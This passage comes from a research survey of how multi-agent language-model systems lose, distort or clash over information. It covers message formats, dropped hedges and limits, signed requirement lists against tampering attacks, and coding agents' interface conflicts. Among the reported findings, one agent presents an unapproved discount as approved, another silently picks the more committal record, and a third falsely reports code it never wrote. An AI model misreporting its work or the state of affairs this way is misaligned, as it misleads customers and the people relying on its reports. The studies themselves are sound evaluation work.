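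Zeng suggests that the fixed keys helped by giving every fact a set place in the message. Key-value lines, which had no fixed keys, started at a similar level to JSON but lost three times as much. But JSON was the only format with fixed keys, and models have also seen a lot of it in training, so either could explain its smaller losses. Careful prose was still ahead of JSON after six messages. If the losses continued at the same rates, JSON would overtake it after nine or ten messages, more than any relay in the test had.

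About 99% of the small model's JSON messages had valid syntax, but a fifth to a quarter of the facts they were meant to convey were missing or wrong, so checking only the syntax would have missed most of these errors.

Zeng also tested whether a format helps agents correct mistakes. In relays run by the small model, software replaced the owner's name in the third message with a plausible wrong one. The wrong name was still in the sixth message in 83–100% of the relays, depending on the format. In matching relays without the change, the right name survived in 86–100%. The formats therefore preserved the wrong name about as well as the right one. The wrong name did not detectably damage the other eleven facts.

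No agent could have corrected this mistake, because nothing else in the brief revealed the right name. An order that lists both the item prices and the total would let an agent notice a wrong price. Zeng didn't test facts that can be checked against each other.

### When each agent has to change the message

Zeng's agents had to pass on everything, but most agents in a working team summarise, select or rewrite what they receive, and the results can then be much worse. Zeng cites a study of delegated work by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng attributes the difference to those stages transforming the content.

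In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents turn a technical report into an advertisement. An engineer agent interpreted the report, a designer agent wrote the copy from that interpretation, and a product manager agent polished it. Only the engineer saw the report. GPT-5 scored how far the final text had drifted from the report, from 1 for full agreement to 10 for invention. A score of 4 to 6 meant the text left out important limits, for example by calling a device "beach-ready" when it was waterproof only in pools.

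The average scores for the five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Huang and colleagues counted 61 changes of meaning. Most were omissions (32) or exaggerations (24), which are normal in advertisements. Only three were serious misrepresentations and two were inventions. All the tests used the same three-agent arrangement, so they don't show how much a single agent with access to the report would have distorted it.

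Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied a task in which accuracy mattered. A customer wanted an 18% discount on a contract renewal. In a meeting, one finance manager was personally inclined to support it, but the pricing committee, which had the authority to approve it, wasn't there and hadn't received a request. Only the first agent read the meeting transcript. Agents then wrote a summary, an entry in the customer database, a sales forecast and an email to the customer, and a sales agent decided whether to send the email. The researchers ran this workflow 150 times with ten models.

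Of 146 first summaries, 137 left out the manager's hedge, so a tentative opinion read like a firm one. Only three were wrong about whether anyone had approved the discount. But 43 of the 150 database entries misstated the decision. The database allowed only four status values, none of which meant "one manager is in favour and the committee hasn't been asked", and it rejected notes longer than 200 characters. In 38 of the 150 runs, the email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

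In one run, the first summary left out the hedge and the database recorded the request as reviewed. Two later messages still mentioned that the discount needed approval. The agent that combined these messages had earlier noticed that the approval was missing, but it wrote an email presenting the discount as approved.

Later agents often stopped such errors. The status was wrong somewhere in 96 runs, and in 60 of these the error never reached the customer, most often because the sales agent withheld or corrected the email. But when the database entry and the summary disagreed, the agent that combined them chose the version implying more commitment in 41 of 50 cases, and it never pointed out the contradiction.

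Better fields seem an obvious remedy, because the original four values couldn't express the true state of affairs. Ma and colleagues tried this and three other changes, with 30 runs of each:

| Arrangement | Emails sent | Emails with a wrong status |
|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | 21 | 9 |
| Four more database fields, including fields about the approver | 25 | 12 |
| Rule to prefer the less committal version when records disagree | 21 | 5 |
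| Automatic question to the approver | 20 | 7 |
| More time before the end of the quarter | 13 | 5 |

The extra fields didn't help. With them, 48% of sent emails had the wrong status, compared with 43% in the original workflow, and the agents contacted the approver less often than in any other arrangement. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may take completed approval fields as evidence that somebody has given approval. The rule for disagreements looks more promising because the agents sent just as many emails and got fewer wrong. But with only 30 runs of each arrangement, all these differences could be due to chance.

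The automatic question also shows that agents can receive the right information without using it. The approver replied in 29 of the 30 runs, but seven emails were still wrong. The reply didn't by itself correct the records that agents had already written.

Ma and colleagues also had an auditing agent examine 100 traces from the collection behind the MAST taxonomy. It repeatedly found later agents treating earlier agents' uncertain or mistaken claims as established fact.

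### Limits that disappear in summaries

Agents can lose restrictions the same way they lose hedges. A customer may give a phone number for the courier's use only, and a summary may keep the number but drop the restriction. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several 2026 studies of this problem. In *Facts Without Rules*, agents' summaries kept facts but dropped the markers that limited how other agents could use them. Stating the limits explicitly reduced leaks of private information, but typed JSON wasn't reliably better than free text.

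Li and Wang measured how often facts about company policy were lost or weakened in financial tasks. The rate was 0% when one agent did all the work and 85% when an orchestrator using a 32-billion-parameter model delegated it. In another study, Wang and colleagues found that shortening an agent's context removed side constraints, and that keeping those constraints in a separate channel restored them. In *MasDrift*, Xu and colleagues reduced unauthorised actions by referring every model call back to the original request.

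The last two remedies keep the original wording available, so that agents don't depend entirely on each other's summaries. This takes more tokens. Huang and colleagues considered showing every agent all the earlier documents and concluded that this would use too many tokens, but a short list of constraints uses far fewer than a whole history.

### Fields need instructions too

Structured messages may also do poorly because nobody has told the agents how to use the fields. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, examined this with prompt optimisers, programs that rewrite agents' system prompts and keep the versions that score best. Their teams answered questions from HotpotQA and solved programming problems, using three kinds of message. Agents wrote unrestricted prose, filled a few labelled slots with prose, or completed JSON-style fields that mostly offered a fixed set of values. The scores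 are averages over four ways of organising the team and both sets of tasks:

| Messages | Original prompts | After optimiser GEPA | After optimiser MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 21.1% | 22.8% | 21.3% |
| Labelled prose | 18.6% | 21.0% | 23.4% |
| Fixed fields | 17.9% | 22.1% | 24.1% |

Teams that used fixed fields did worst with the original prompts but gained the most from better ones. With one optimiser they ended slightly behind teams that used free prose, and with the other they ended ahead. Bai and Shi think explicit fields help an improvement in one agent's behaviour reach the others.

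The result is fragile because one of the eight combinations of team and task, which rose from 28% to 48% with MIPRO and fixed fields, accounts for two-fifths of the total gain in that condition. The scores also measure final answers, so they don't show directly whether agents understood each other better. They do show that the best-scoring format can depend on the prompts. A developer who adds a schema but keeps prompts written for prose may therefore see scores fall and wrongly blame the schema.

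### From a customer's order to a valid record

Meaning can also change before any agent passes a message on, when a model first turns a person's words into fields. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested this with a benchmark called OrderBench. It has 300 restaurant orders, a menu of seven items and a correct record for each order. The record says whether to accept the order, reject it for safety or ask the customer a question, and lists the items and any allergies or dietary restrictions. Four models processed every order twice, making 2,400 calls in all. In one run the prompt merely described the schema, and in the other the provider's software enforced it. These are the results with enforcement:

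| Model | Valid record | Completely correct record | Accepted an order it should have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B also produced only valid records without enforcement, and 83.0% of them were completely correct. The difference between 83.0% and 81.3% could be chance. Enforcement helped Llama far more with the format, raising its share of valid records from 68.7% to 100%. Its share of correct records rose only from 31.7% to 36.0%, which could also be chance, but with enforcement Llama accepted significantly fewer orders that it should have stopped.

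One customer asked for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." Qwen3 produced a valid record of a different order:

```
right    1 vegan bowl with avocado
         1 vegan bowl without avocado
wrong    2 vegan bowls with avocado
```

The model also accepted another customer's order for pineapple on a burger, which the restaurant doesn't offer, and a third customer's order of "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries". Li recommends checking each record against the menu and safety rules, and asking the customer about any record that fails. These checks would catch the pineapple, and would catch the cheese sauce if the model had recorded that the customer avoids dairy. They would miss the extra avocado, because a customer could reasonably order two bowls with avocado.

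Li's definition of a correct record is strict. For example, a record that omits a default size fails, even if the kitchen would prepare the right meal anyway. With enforcement, GPT-OSS-120B chose wrongly between accepting, rejecting and asking in only about 4 of the 300 cases. On orders that conflicted with the customer's diet, however, only 37% of its records were completely correct. Since its choices were nearly always right, most of the incorrect records must have errors in the items or restrictions. An agent that relied on the recorded restrictions might therefore act wrongly, although reading only the decision would usually lead it to act correctly.

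### A signed list of requirements

One way to catch these errors is to link the original words of each requirement to a test. Chen and colleagues built a system that does this for requests about computer access, payments and suppliers. Only one agent, the orchestrator, sees the original request. Two worker agents each propose part of the decision, and a merging agent combines their proposals. Each request contains two mandatory requirements, along with preferences, background details and an earlier rule that no longer applies.

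The orchestrator writes a list of requirements. Every item has a quote from the request and a predicate, which is a condition that software can evaluate as true or false. For a shop's order, an item might look like this:

```
quote       "Packing and delivery must cost no more than
             50 dollars in total."
predicate   packing + delivery ≤ 50
```

The harness checks that each item's quote appears word for word in the request and that its predicate follows a fixed grammar, and it drops any item that fails. It then signs the list with a secret key that no model sees, computing a code that depends on every character. The receiving software verifies the code and stops the work if the text has been changed.

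At the end, ordinary code evaluates every predicate on the merging agent's decision. If packing costs 20 dollars and delivery costs 35, the total is 55 and the decision fails, even though each worker's figure is acceptable on its own. The merging agent then gets one chance to correct the decision. If the new decision also fails, the system takes no action.

Chen and colleagues compared this system with simpler handoffs on 48 tasks, using Qwen3-8B for all the agents. Without any attack, the results were:

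| Handoff | Met all requirements | Violated a requirement | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| JSON, with a model checking the decision | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Unsigned list, with code checking the decision | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Signed list, with code checking the decision | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |

JSON alone did little better than free text. Checking the decision led to a large improvement, but by stopping bad decisions rather than producing more good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the task. Delaying a payment until a person can approve it the next day is usually better than making one that breaks the rules, but a system that refuses four requests in ten leaves people a lot of work.

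The researchers also subjected each system to attacks that altered a requirement or led an agent to disregard it. With JSON, 69.4% of runs ended in a decision that violated a requirement, compared with 9.0% with signed lists. Signing mattered most when the attacker changed the requirements as they passed between agents. With an unsigned list, 79.2% of these runs ended in violations, because the code checked the decision against the altered list and approved it. With a signed list, none did, because the software rejected every altered list. However, the system also completed none of those tasks, so the attacker could still stop the work.

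### Checking with code and with a model

A language model could also do the final check. To compare the two fairly, Chen and colleagues had a model judge the same decisions as the code, with the same information but without the power to stop them. Qwen3-8B had made 61 decisions that violated a requirement under attacks on the workers and the merging agent. The code caught 78.7% of them, and the judging model caught 59.0%. On 28 decisions that met every requirement, the code's false alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the judging model's.

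The code runs in microseconds, while a checking model adds calls. Averaged over all the conditions, JSON with a deciding model used 51% more tokens than plain JSON. The signed list used 25% more, including the tokens for a model that ran only for comparison. Code has an advantage only when the requirements can be written as predicates. "Packing and delivery must cost at most 50 dollars" can be, but "be polite to the customer" can't. Chen and colleagues used one prompt and one small model for the checker, and a stronger model might do better.

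A checker can only test decisions against the requirements it receives. When an attacker altered the requirements in transit, the model gpt-oss-20b committed violations in 83.3% of runs with plain JSON. The share was the same when a model checked the decisions, because the checker was comparing them with the altered text.

### Errors made before signing

The results were less favourable with two other models, on 36 tasks each. The table gives the share of decisions that violated a requirement:

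| Model | JSON, no attack | Signed list, no attack | JSON, altered in transit | Signed list, altered in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 91.7% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 83.3% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 0% |

The protection against alteration held for all three models. But without an attack, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b already met the requirements in more than 90% of tasks using plain JSON, and the signed list slightly increased their violations. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether these increases were statistically significant. With gpt-oss-20b, the share of tasks that ended in a correct decision also fell from 97.2% to 63.9%, partly because the orchestrator produced no usable list in 8 of the 36 tasks.

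The remaining violations came from errors in the list. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a correct list, it committed no violations under any of these conditions, and correct decisions without an attack rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. When Qwen3-8B wrote the list itself, it often recorded a preference as a mandatory requirement, as it did in 54 of the 139 items that passed the first checks. The harness kept these items because their quotes were genuine. Ma and colleagues' agents similarly kept the subject of a statement but changed how binding it was when they turned one manager's opinion into a company decision.

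A signature can't help with such errors because it protects whatever the orchestrator wrote, right or wrong. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with attacks that misled the orchestrator before it made the list. The share of violations with signed lists rose to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In all these violations, the list was already wrong when the harness signed it.

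They then designed a check to run before signing. Software looks through the user's text for words such as "must" and "only", and refuses to sign if a sentence contains one and no valid item on the list covers that sentence. Together with several related rules, the check would have blocked every violation from these attacks in the recorded runs. It would also have refused 45.8% of ordinary requests to Qwen3-8B, 22.2% to gemma-4-12b and 11.1% to gpt-oss-20b. Of the 22 ordinary requests to Qwen3-8B that it would have refused, 7 had led to violations, 11 had produced no decision and 4 had ended correctly. The result against attacks is a best case, because the researchers took some of the check's word lists from the attacks themselves, and a requirement in different words could get past it.

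### Which results depend on small models

Much of the evidence that formats differ comes from models that few developers would now choose for difficult work. In Zeng's relays, the gap between the best and worst formats after six messages was 20.5 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3 points with the strong one. A partial repeat with another strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, also showed little loss after the first message. Small models still matter because developers use them to pass on messages cheaply. Zeng advises choosing a format that suits the weakest agent in the chain.

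Chen and colleagues' main results likewise come from a model with 8 billion parameters. They also gave 12 of the tasks to GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model. Without an attack, it violated no requirements with plain JSON and one requirement with a signed list. When an attacker altered the requirements in transit, it violated them in 7 of the 12 tasks with JSON and in none with a signed list. For stronger models, then, the main reason to sign the list is to protect against tampering.

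Ma and colleagues' study is the main evidence that larger models also change meaning. All ten models they ran in this workflow sent at least one email with a wrong status, but the number ranged from 1 in 15 runs for Grok 4.3 and 2 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 9 for DeepSeek V3.2. Better models evidently make the mistake less often. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, wasn't among the ten, and Chen and colleagues didn't test it either.

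The studies agree most closely on where errors begin, which is in the first conversion of the information. Zeng's agents lost many facts when they first converted the brief, Ma and colleagues' agents dropped the hedge in the first summary, and Chen and colleagues' orchestrator misclassified preferences when it wrote the list. Developers with limited time or money should therefore concentrate on the first conversion. Zeng suggests having a strong model write the structured message and cheaper models pass it on, but nobody has tested this.

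Another precaution is to send the source along with the value. The order agent could write:

```
{"deliver_by": "2027-04-03",
 "source": "It has to be with us by 3 April if possible."}
```

The `deliver_by` field is valid and its date is right, but the customer wrote "if possible", so the deadline is a preference. A warehouse agent that reads only the field might pay for an expensive courier to meet the deadline, while one that also reads the customer's sentence can ask whether a day's delay would matter.

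## Whether coding agents working in parallel agree on interfaces

Shared code is the clearest test of whether agents understand each other. When two agents write parts of the same program, anyone can combine the parts, run them and find out within minutes whether the agents made the same assumptions. In other work, a misunderstanding can take longer to show. If a warehouse agent misreads a deadline, for example, the mistake may go unnoticed until a parcel arrives late. The assumptions that coding agents need to share are mostly about interfaces: what a function is called, which values it needs, what it returns and how the program stores its data.

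### Three kinds of conflict

Programmers working in parallel each change their own copy of the code, called a branch, and later merge the branches with a tool such as Git. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict between branches.

A textual conflict occurs when two branches change the same lines, or when one branch edits a file that the other deletes. If one agent raises a delivery fee from 4 to 5 dollars and another raises it to 6, Git can't merge the two edits automatically and reports a conflict.

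In a build conflict, the text merges but the compiler rejects the program. Suppose one agent changes the function `ship(order)` so that it also requires a deadline, while another agent adds a call that supplies only the order. The changes are in different files, so Git combines them, but the new call doesn't match the changed function. Python doesn't check for this mismatch in advance, so the error appears only when the call runs.

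In a semantic conflict, the program merges and builds but does the wrong thing. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a service that reads prices from a database. One agent adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price for quick access, and makes the existing update function delete the copy when the price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes straight to the database:

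```
get_price("x")            returns 100 and keeps a copy
bulk_update({"x": 80})    changes only the database
get_price("x")            returns 100, but should return 80
```

Each agent's code works in isolation, but the cache relies on every price update deleting the old copy, and the second agent never received that rule.

Agents often work in conditions where such conflicts could arise. Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. When the researchers merged a sample of these overlapping pull requests in pairs, they found textual conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. A follow-up paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided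 Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 projects. It found conflicts in 28.3% of same-product pairs and 43.3% of different-product pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

The follow-up also found that 79 of 167 textual conflicts arose between pull requests that had changed none of the same files. The branches had started from different versions of the project, so each merge also involved earlier changes. Giving agents separate files to edit therefore doesn't rule out even textual conflicts, the simplest kind. Neither study looked for build or semantic conflicts.

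### One class, two ways to store students

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested how much a written specification helps agents make compatible choices. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half the methods of a Python class. They couldn't communicate, and neither saw the constructor, which sets up the shared data. One agent's prompt told it to store collections as lists, and the other's told it to use dictionaries.

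One of the 51 tasks was a class for recording students' marks. From a specification that contained only the names of the methods and their parameters, the agents produced code that included these lines:

```
agent A    self.students = []
           self.students.append(student)

agent B    self.scores = {}
           self.scores[(student_id, course_id)] = score
```

Each agent also set up the other's fields in its own way, so A had a list of scores and B had a dictionary of students. No single constructor works for both halves, because a list can't store a score under a pair of identifiers and a dictionary has no `append` operation. When Chacón Sartori joined the two halves directly, the class failed all 31 tests.

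The example has another problem besides the mismatch between lists and dictionaries. The specification said that `add_student` takes a name, a grade and a major, but agent A's version takes an identifier and a name. Tests that supplied all three values would have failed even if both agents had chosen dictionaries.

Across all the tasks, agents passed more tests when the specification said more. A single agent, which had no preference for lists or dictionaries and could see the constructor, wrote the whole class for comparison:

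| Specification | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions that name no data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and parameters only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

A description such as "add to the `job_listings` list" often led an agent that preferred dictionaries to use a list instead, while "publish positions" left it free to use a dictionary. Even with the fullest specification, two agents did about 30 points worse than one.

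About half of the gap came from hiding the constructor. In a further experiment, both agents saw it and were told to keep it unchanged, and the average gap fell to 15.7 points. Chacón Sartori concludes that dividing the work itself hurts performance. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every pair still had opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries. The remaining gap may come from those instructions, which few developers would deliberately give to agents working on one class.

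### Finding the clash in the syntax trees

Software can detect this kind of clash before anyone runs the code. Chacón Sartori's detector turns each agent's program into an abstract syntax tree, the same kind of structure that some researchers want agents to use for instructions. It then looks for places where both programs set up the same field:

```
agent A                    agent B
assign                     assign
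├── self.students          ├── self.students
└── list                   └── dictionary
```

The field has the same name in both trees but a different type of value, so the detector reports a conflict. It found three such conflicts in the students example, in the fields `students`, `courses` and `scores`. It also warned that agent A adds to `students` with a list operation while agent B's code depends on the same field. The comparison doesn't require a language model.

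When the agents had only names and parameters, 96.7% of the tasks flagged by the detector failed more than half their tests. With full specifications, only 43.5% did, because many of the remaining differences were harmless. The detector also missed 37% of all failures. For example, it misses the mismatch when two agents both use dictionaries but store a student's name under different keys, because their trees show matching types.

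Detecting a clash doesn't tell anyone how to fix it. Chacón Sartori gave the two conflicting halves of 53 classes to a third agent, which had to merge them:

| What the merging agent received | Tests passed, all classes | Tests passed, students example |
|---|---|---|
| Names and parameters | 52.7% | 14 of 31 |
| Names and parameters, with conflict report | 52.7% | 2 of 31 |
| Full specification | 88.9% | 30 of 31 |
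| Full specification, with conflict report | 82.3% | 30 of 31 |

The conflict report showed that the agents disagreed about `students`, but not whether the tests expected a list or a dictionary. Given the full specification, which included that information, the merging agent matched the 88.3% test pass rate of a single agent that wrote the whole class. But it may have rewritten the class from the specification, in which case the two earlier agents' work saved little. The safer conclusion is that agents should have the full specification before they start.

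### Patches that pass alone and fail together

A failed merge doesn't prove that two agents misunderstood each other, because one of them may have written faulty code. Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to separate these causes. They run the same set of tests on each agent's patch, or set of changes, and then on both patches together:

```
                     test 1    test 2    test 3
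patch A alone        pass      pass      fail
patch B alone        pass      pass      pass
A and B together     pass      fail      fail
```

Only test 2 counts as interference. Test 3 fails with patch A alone, so the combination isn't to blame.

The researchers at first ran only an agent's own tests on its separate patch but ran both agents' tests on the merged code, so some faults in single patches looked like interference. After they switched to using the same tests each time and discarded agents' edits to the test files, they found interference in only 1 of 834 runs. These runs used 417 pairs of past pull requests from Django, a widely used Python web framework. Human developers had already reviewed and merged the original pull requests, which may have removed most clashes between the tasks.

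The researchers therefore constructed clashes by making three kinds of change to each of 12 helper functions from Django: a new name, an extra required value, or a different type of result. GPT-5.5 was not told about the upcoming changes and wrote code that used the original helpers. All 12 helpers produced failures, and interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

In another 108 runs, the agent first received a short message describing the finished change, which prevented the failure in 89 of them (82%). The message was ideal because a program wrote it from a complete record of the change. An agent halfway through its work can only describe what it expects to do, and nobody has tested how well such messages work on these tasks.

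Xia and colleagues warn that the 97% doesn't estimate how often interference occurs in practice. They required the agent to call a function that somebody else was altering, so failure was almost certain. The 82% is more informative because it shows that a current model can usually adapt its code if it learns exactly what has changed, but that even a complete and accurate message sometimes isn't enough.

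### What agents tell each other

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature on its own branch, and the two features affected the same code. The agents could write their own messages to each other at any time. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that added both features.

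The agents used as much as a fifth of their steps for messages. The messages reduced textual conflicts with most of the models but didn't significantly raise any model's success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain why with a task from Jinja, a library that fills in templates for web pages. One agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, off by default, to a function that groups items, such as users by city. The option determines whether "CA" and "ca" belong in the same group. The other agent had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups.

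The agents exchanged 10 messages with more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first agent mentioned the right default. The second also added `case_sensitive` to its own copy, to avoid a textual conflict, but reported that the option was on by default. Neither agent commented on the difference, and the task failed. They could have settled the matter by agreeing on one line of code:

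```
case_sensitive: bool = False
```

The agents may have talked so much about location partly because their prompt told them to prevent merge conflicts by exchanging exact file paths and line ranges. The prompt didn't mention names or default values.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, the agents didn't exchange the necessary information, for example because one ignored a direct question.

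One agent promised to add two parameters, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to a constructor and later reported that it had added both. The merged code contained only `fallback_processor`, and the tests failed. The other agent couldn't check the claim because it had no access to the first agent's branch. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the line of code into such messages. A harness with access to both branches could also check the syntax tree for the promised parameters.

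### Separate requests from separate people

In large projects, developers often give their agents tasks without knowing what their colleagues have asked for. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of such requests. In 85 pairs, the requests compete because they require different changes to the same code. In the other 70, one agent's code must use what the other agent's code produces.

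One competing pair of requests concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a name is valid. The first is to reject names with characters outside the basic English set, such as "křížek". The second is to add an option that accepts names with dots, such as "foo.bar". A single function can easily do both, but when two agents worked separately, one rewrote the body of the function and the other added the option to the old body, so their changes conflicted.

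Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 pairs under different arrangements. The table shows how often the final code met both requests. Tokens are a weighted count that reflects price, relative to one agent doing both tasks:

| Arrangement | Competing requests met | Tokens | Dependent requests met | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
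| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, aware but without messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| In parallel, messages in a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| The same, with agreed checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Checkpoints, with an inbox for each agent | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Messages, and each agent sees both requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

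Telling agents about each other made no significant difference. Giving them inboxes with checkpoints produced significantly better results on competing requests than no contact, but nearly doubled token use. Tests on all 155 pairs with three open-weight models, each in two harnesses, showed a similar pattern. On competing requests, the average success rate fell from 60% for one agent to 19% for two agents unaware of each other, and messages with checkpoints raised it only to 27%.

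Lack of programming skill doesn't explain the drop. When Opus could run the tests while it worked, one agent given both competing requests succeeded 98% of the time. Two agents, each with access to its own tests, succeeded 38% of the time, even though each agent's code passed its own tests in 98% of cases.

Among the arrangements that kept the two requests separate, working in turn helped most, because the second agent could read the first one's finished code. However, the second agent removed that code in 15% of handoffs when it saw only the current files, and in 30% when it also saw who had made each change. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the other's work for a failed attempt at their own task. Taking turns also becomes impractical in a large team, since the hundredth agent would have to wait for 99 others.

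The messages in ParallACT were better than those Khatua and colleagues had seen in January. The agents discussed the code they actually shared in 88% of conversations about competing requests and 76% of those about dependent ones. They reached a concrete agreement about names, parameters or who would edit what in 59% and 74%, respectively. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Agents mostly checked for messages when they started and when they had nearly finished.

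Some agents agreed on a correct design and still failed. Two agents might write the agreed code with different quotation marks, which caused a textual conflict. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other. In 53% of failures on dependent requests, the code merged without conflict, but the two halves used different names, parameters or forms of data.

Agents did much better when they knew both requests and decided who would change the contested code. Among runs where agents knew both requests, 61% of those with a named owner succeeded on competing requests, compared with 29% of those without. In 15% of the conversations, however, one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew.

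Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs of requests that call for coordination, so ParallACT can't show how often such clashes occur in ordinary work either.

### A shared contract

Contract-Coding tries to settle interfaces before agents write any code. Lin, Zhao and Shi (2026), in *Contract-Coding*, designed it for building whole programs from a short, vague request. One agent turns the request into a shared document called the Language Contract, and another checks it for gaps. Part of a contract for a game might look like this:

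```
file         player.py
owner        Backend Engineer
status       TODO
class        Player
attributes   x : int,  y : int,  health : int
method       def move(dx: int, dy: int) -> None
             "Moves the player by dx and dy."
```

Several agents then write the files in parallel. Each sees the whole contract but not the others' code. A reviewing agent compares each finished file with the contract. If an agent has changed a method's parameters without saying so, the system rejects the file, and the agent must either undo the change or propose an amendment.

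In one game, an agent wrote collision code that used each player's width and height. The contract listed only a position and health, so the agent responsible for `Player` left out the width and height. The reviewer noticed the mismatch and decided that the contract was incomplete. It added the two attributes to the contract and sent `player.py` back to that agent.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on five games, with ten runs of each. The score combines whether the game starts, responds to the player and follows its rules. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the system scored 100% on the two simplest games and 47% on the hardest, which needed at least 15 files. When the agents worked one after another, the hardest game also scored 47% but took 510 seconds instead of 232. On the other four games, the scores for the two arrangements differed by at most 2 points. Working in parallel therefore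 did little or no harm to quality, a much better result than in ParallACT. But these agents were carrying out one request that a single agent had already divided between them.

It is less clear that the contract helped by making interfaces agree. Without it, the score for the game with the collision code fell from 100% to 65%. Lin and colleagues traced the drop to the agents forgetting tasks and never writing some of the required parts. They didn't report how often interfaces disagreed without the contract, so it may have helped mainly as a to-do list.

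The clashes in the other studies show what a contract of this kind could and couldn't settle:

| Clash | Where the contract could settle it |
|---|---|
| Students in a list or a dictionary | The type of the attribute |
| A renamed Django helper | The name of the method, if the other agent sees the amendment in time |
| The default for `case_sensitive` | The method's parameters, if the author includes default values |
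| A bulk update that leaves old prices in the cache | Only the free-text description |
| Two developers' requests to change one Ansible function | Nowhere, until an agent writes down what it plans to change |

Typed entries cover the first three cases well, and software can compare them with the code. The rule about the cache is harder to cover, because the contract's author would have to foresee that someone might add another way to update prices, and the agent that added it would have to read the description and apply it.

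For separate developers, the contract could be a file in the shared project, with a named owner for each interface. Agents would have to amend it before changing an interface. That would help only if other agents saw the amendment before they started editing, but the agents in ParallACT rarely read messages that early. The harness could instead add each amendment to the context of every agent whose code uses that interface. Nobody has tested this on ParallACT's requests.

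## What can be proved about the order of messages

A contract for shared code can specify a function's name and return type, but not which agent acts next. In some of ParallACT's failed runs, each agent left the merging to the other. Every message in such a run can be well formed, because the fault is in the order of events, which a schema for single messages doesn't describe.

Researchers can prove that certain faults of this kind never occur in ordinary programs. Since the 1990s they have developed types that describe whole conversations. Two systems from 2026, ZipperGen and Concordat, apply these methods to language-model agents.

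### A conversation as a type

A session type describes the permitted order and kinds of messages in a conversation. A standard example, which Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, also use, has one program buy a book from another. The session types for the two sides might be:

```
buyer                         seller
send title : string           receive title : string
receive price : number        send price : number
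send choice : true/false      receive choice : true/false
if true:                      if true:
    receive book                  send book
    send payment : number         receive payment : number
end                           end
```

Each send in one column has a matching receive in the other. Before the programs run, a type checker confirms that every path through the buyer's program follows the left column and every path through the seller's follows the right. If both programs pass and keep running, neither can be left waiting for a message that the other will never send.

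Suppose the seller's programmer writes the program to send the book only after payment. The seller waits for the money while the buyer waits for the book. This is a deadlock, a state in which programs or agents wait for messages from one another that never come. A validator that checks single messages would find nothing wrong, since neither program has sent a faulty message. The type checker rejects the seller's program because it tries to receive the payment too early.

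### One description for all participants

Checking each pair is no longer enough when there are three or more participants. A may wait for B, B for C, and C for A. Each pair has a perfectly good conversation planned, but nobody starts. Researchers therefore write one description of the whole interaction and derive each participant's local program from it, a step called projection. Multiparty session types do this for types, and choreographic programming does it for complete programs. As a choreography, the sale looks like this:

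```
buyer → seller    title
seller            looks up the price
seller → buyer    price
buyer             decides whether price < budget
buyer → seller    the decision
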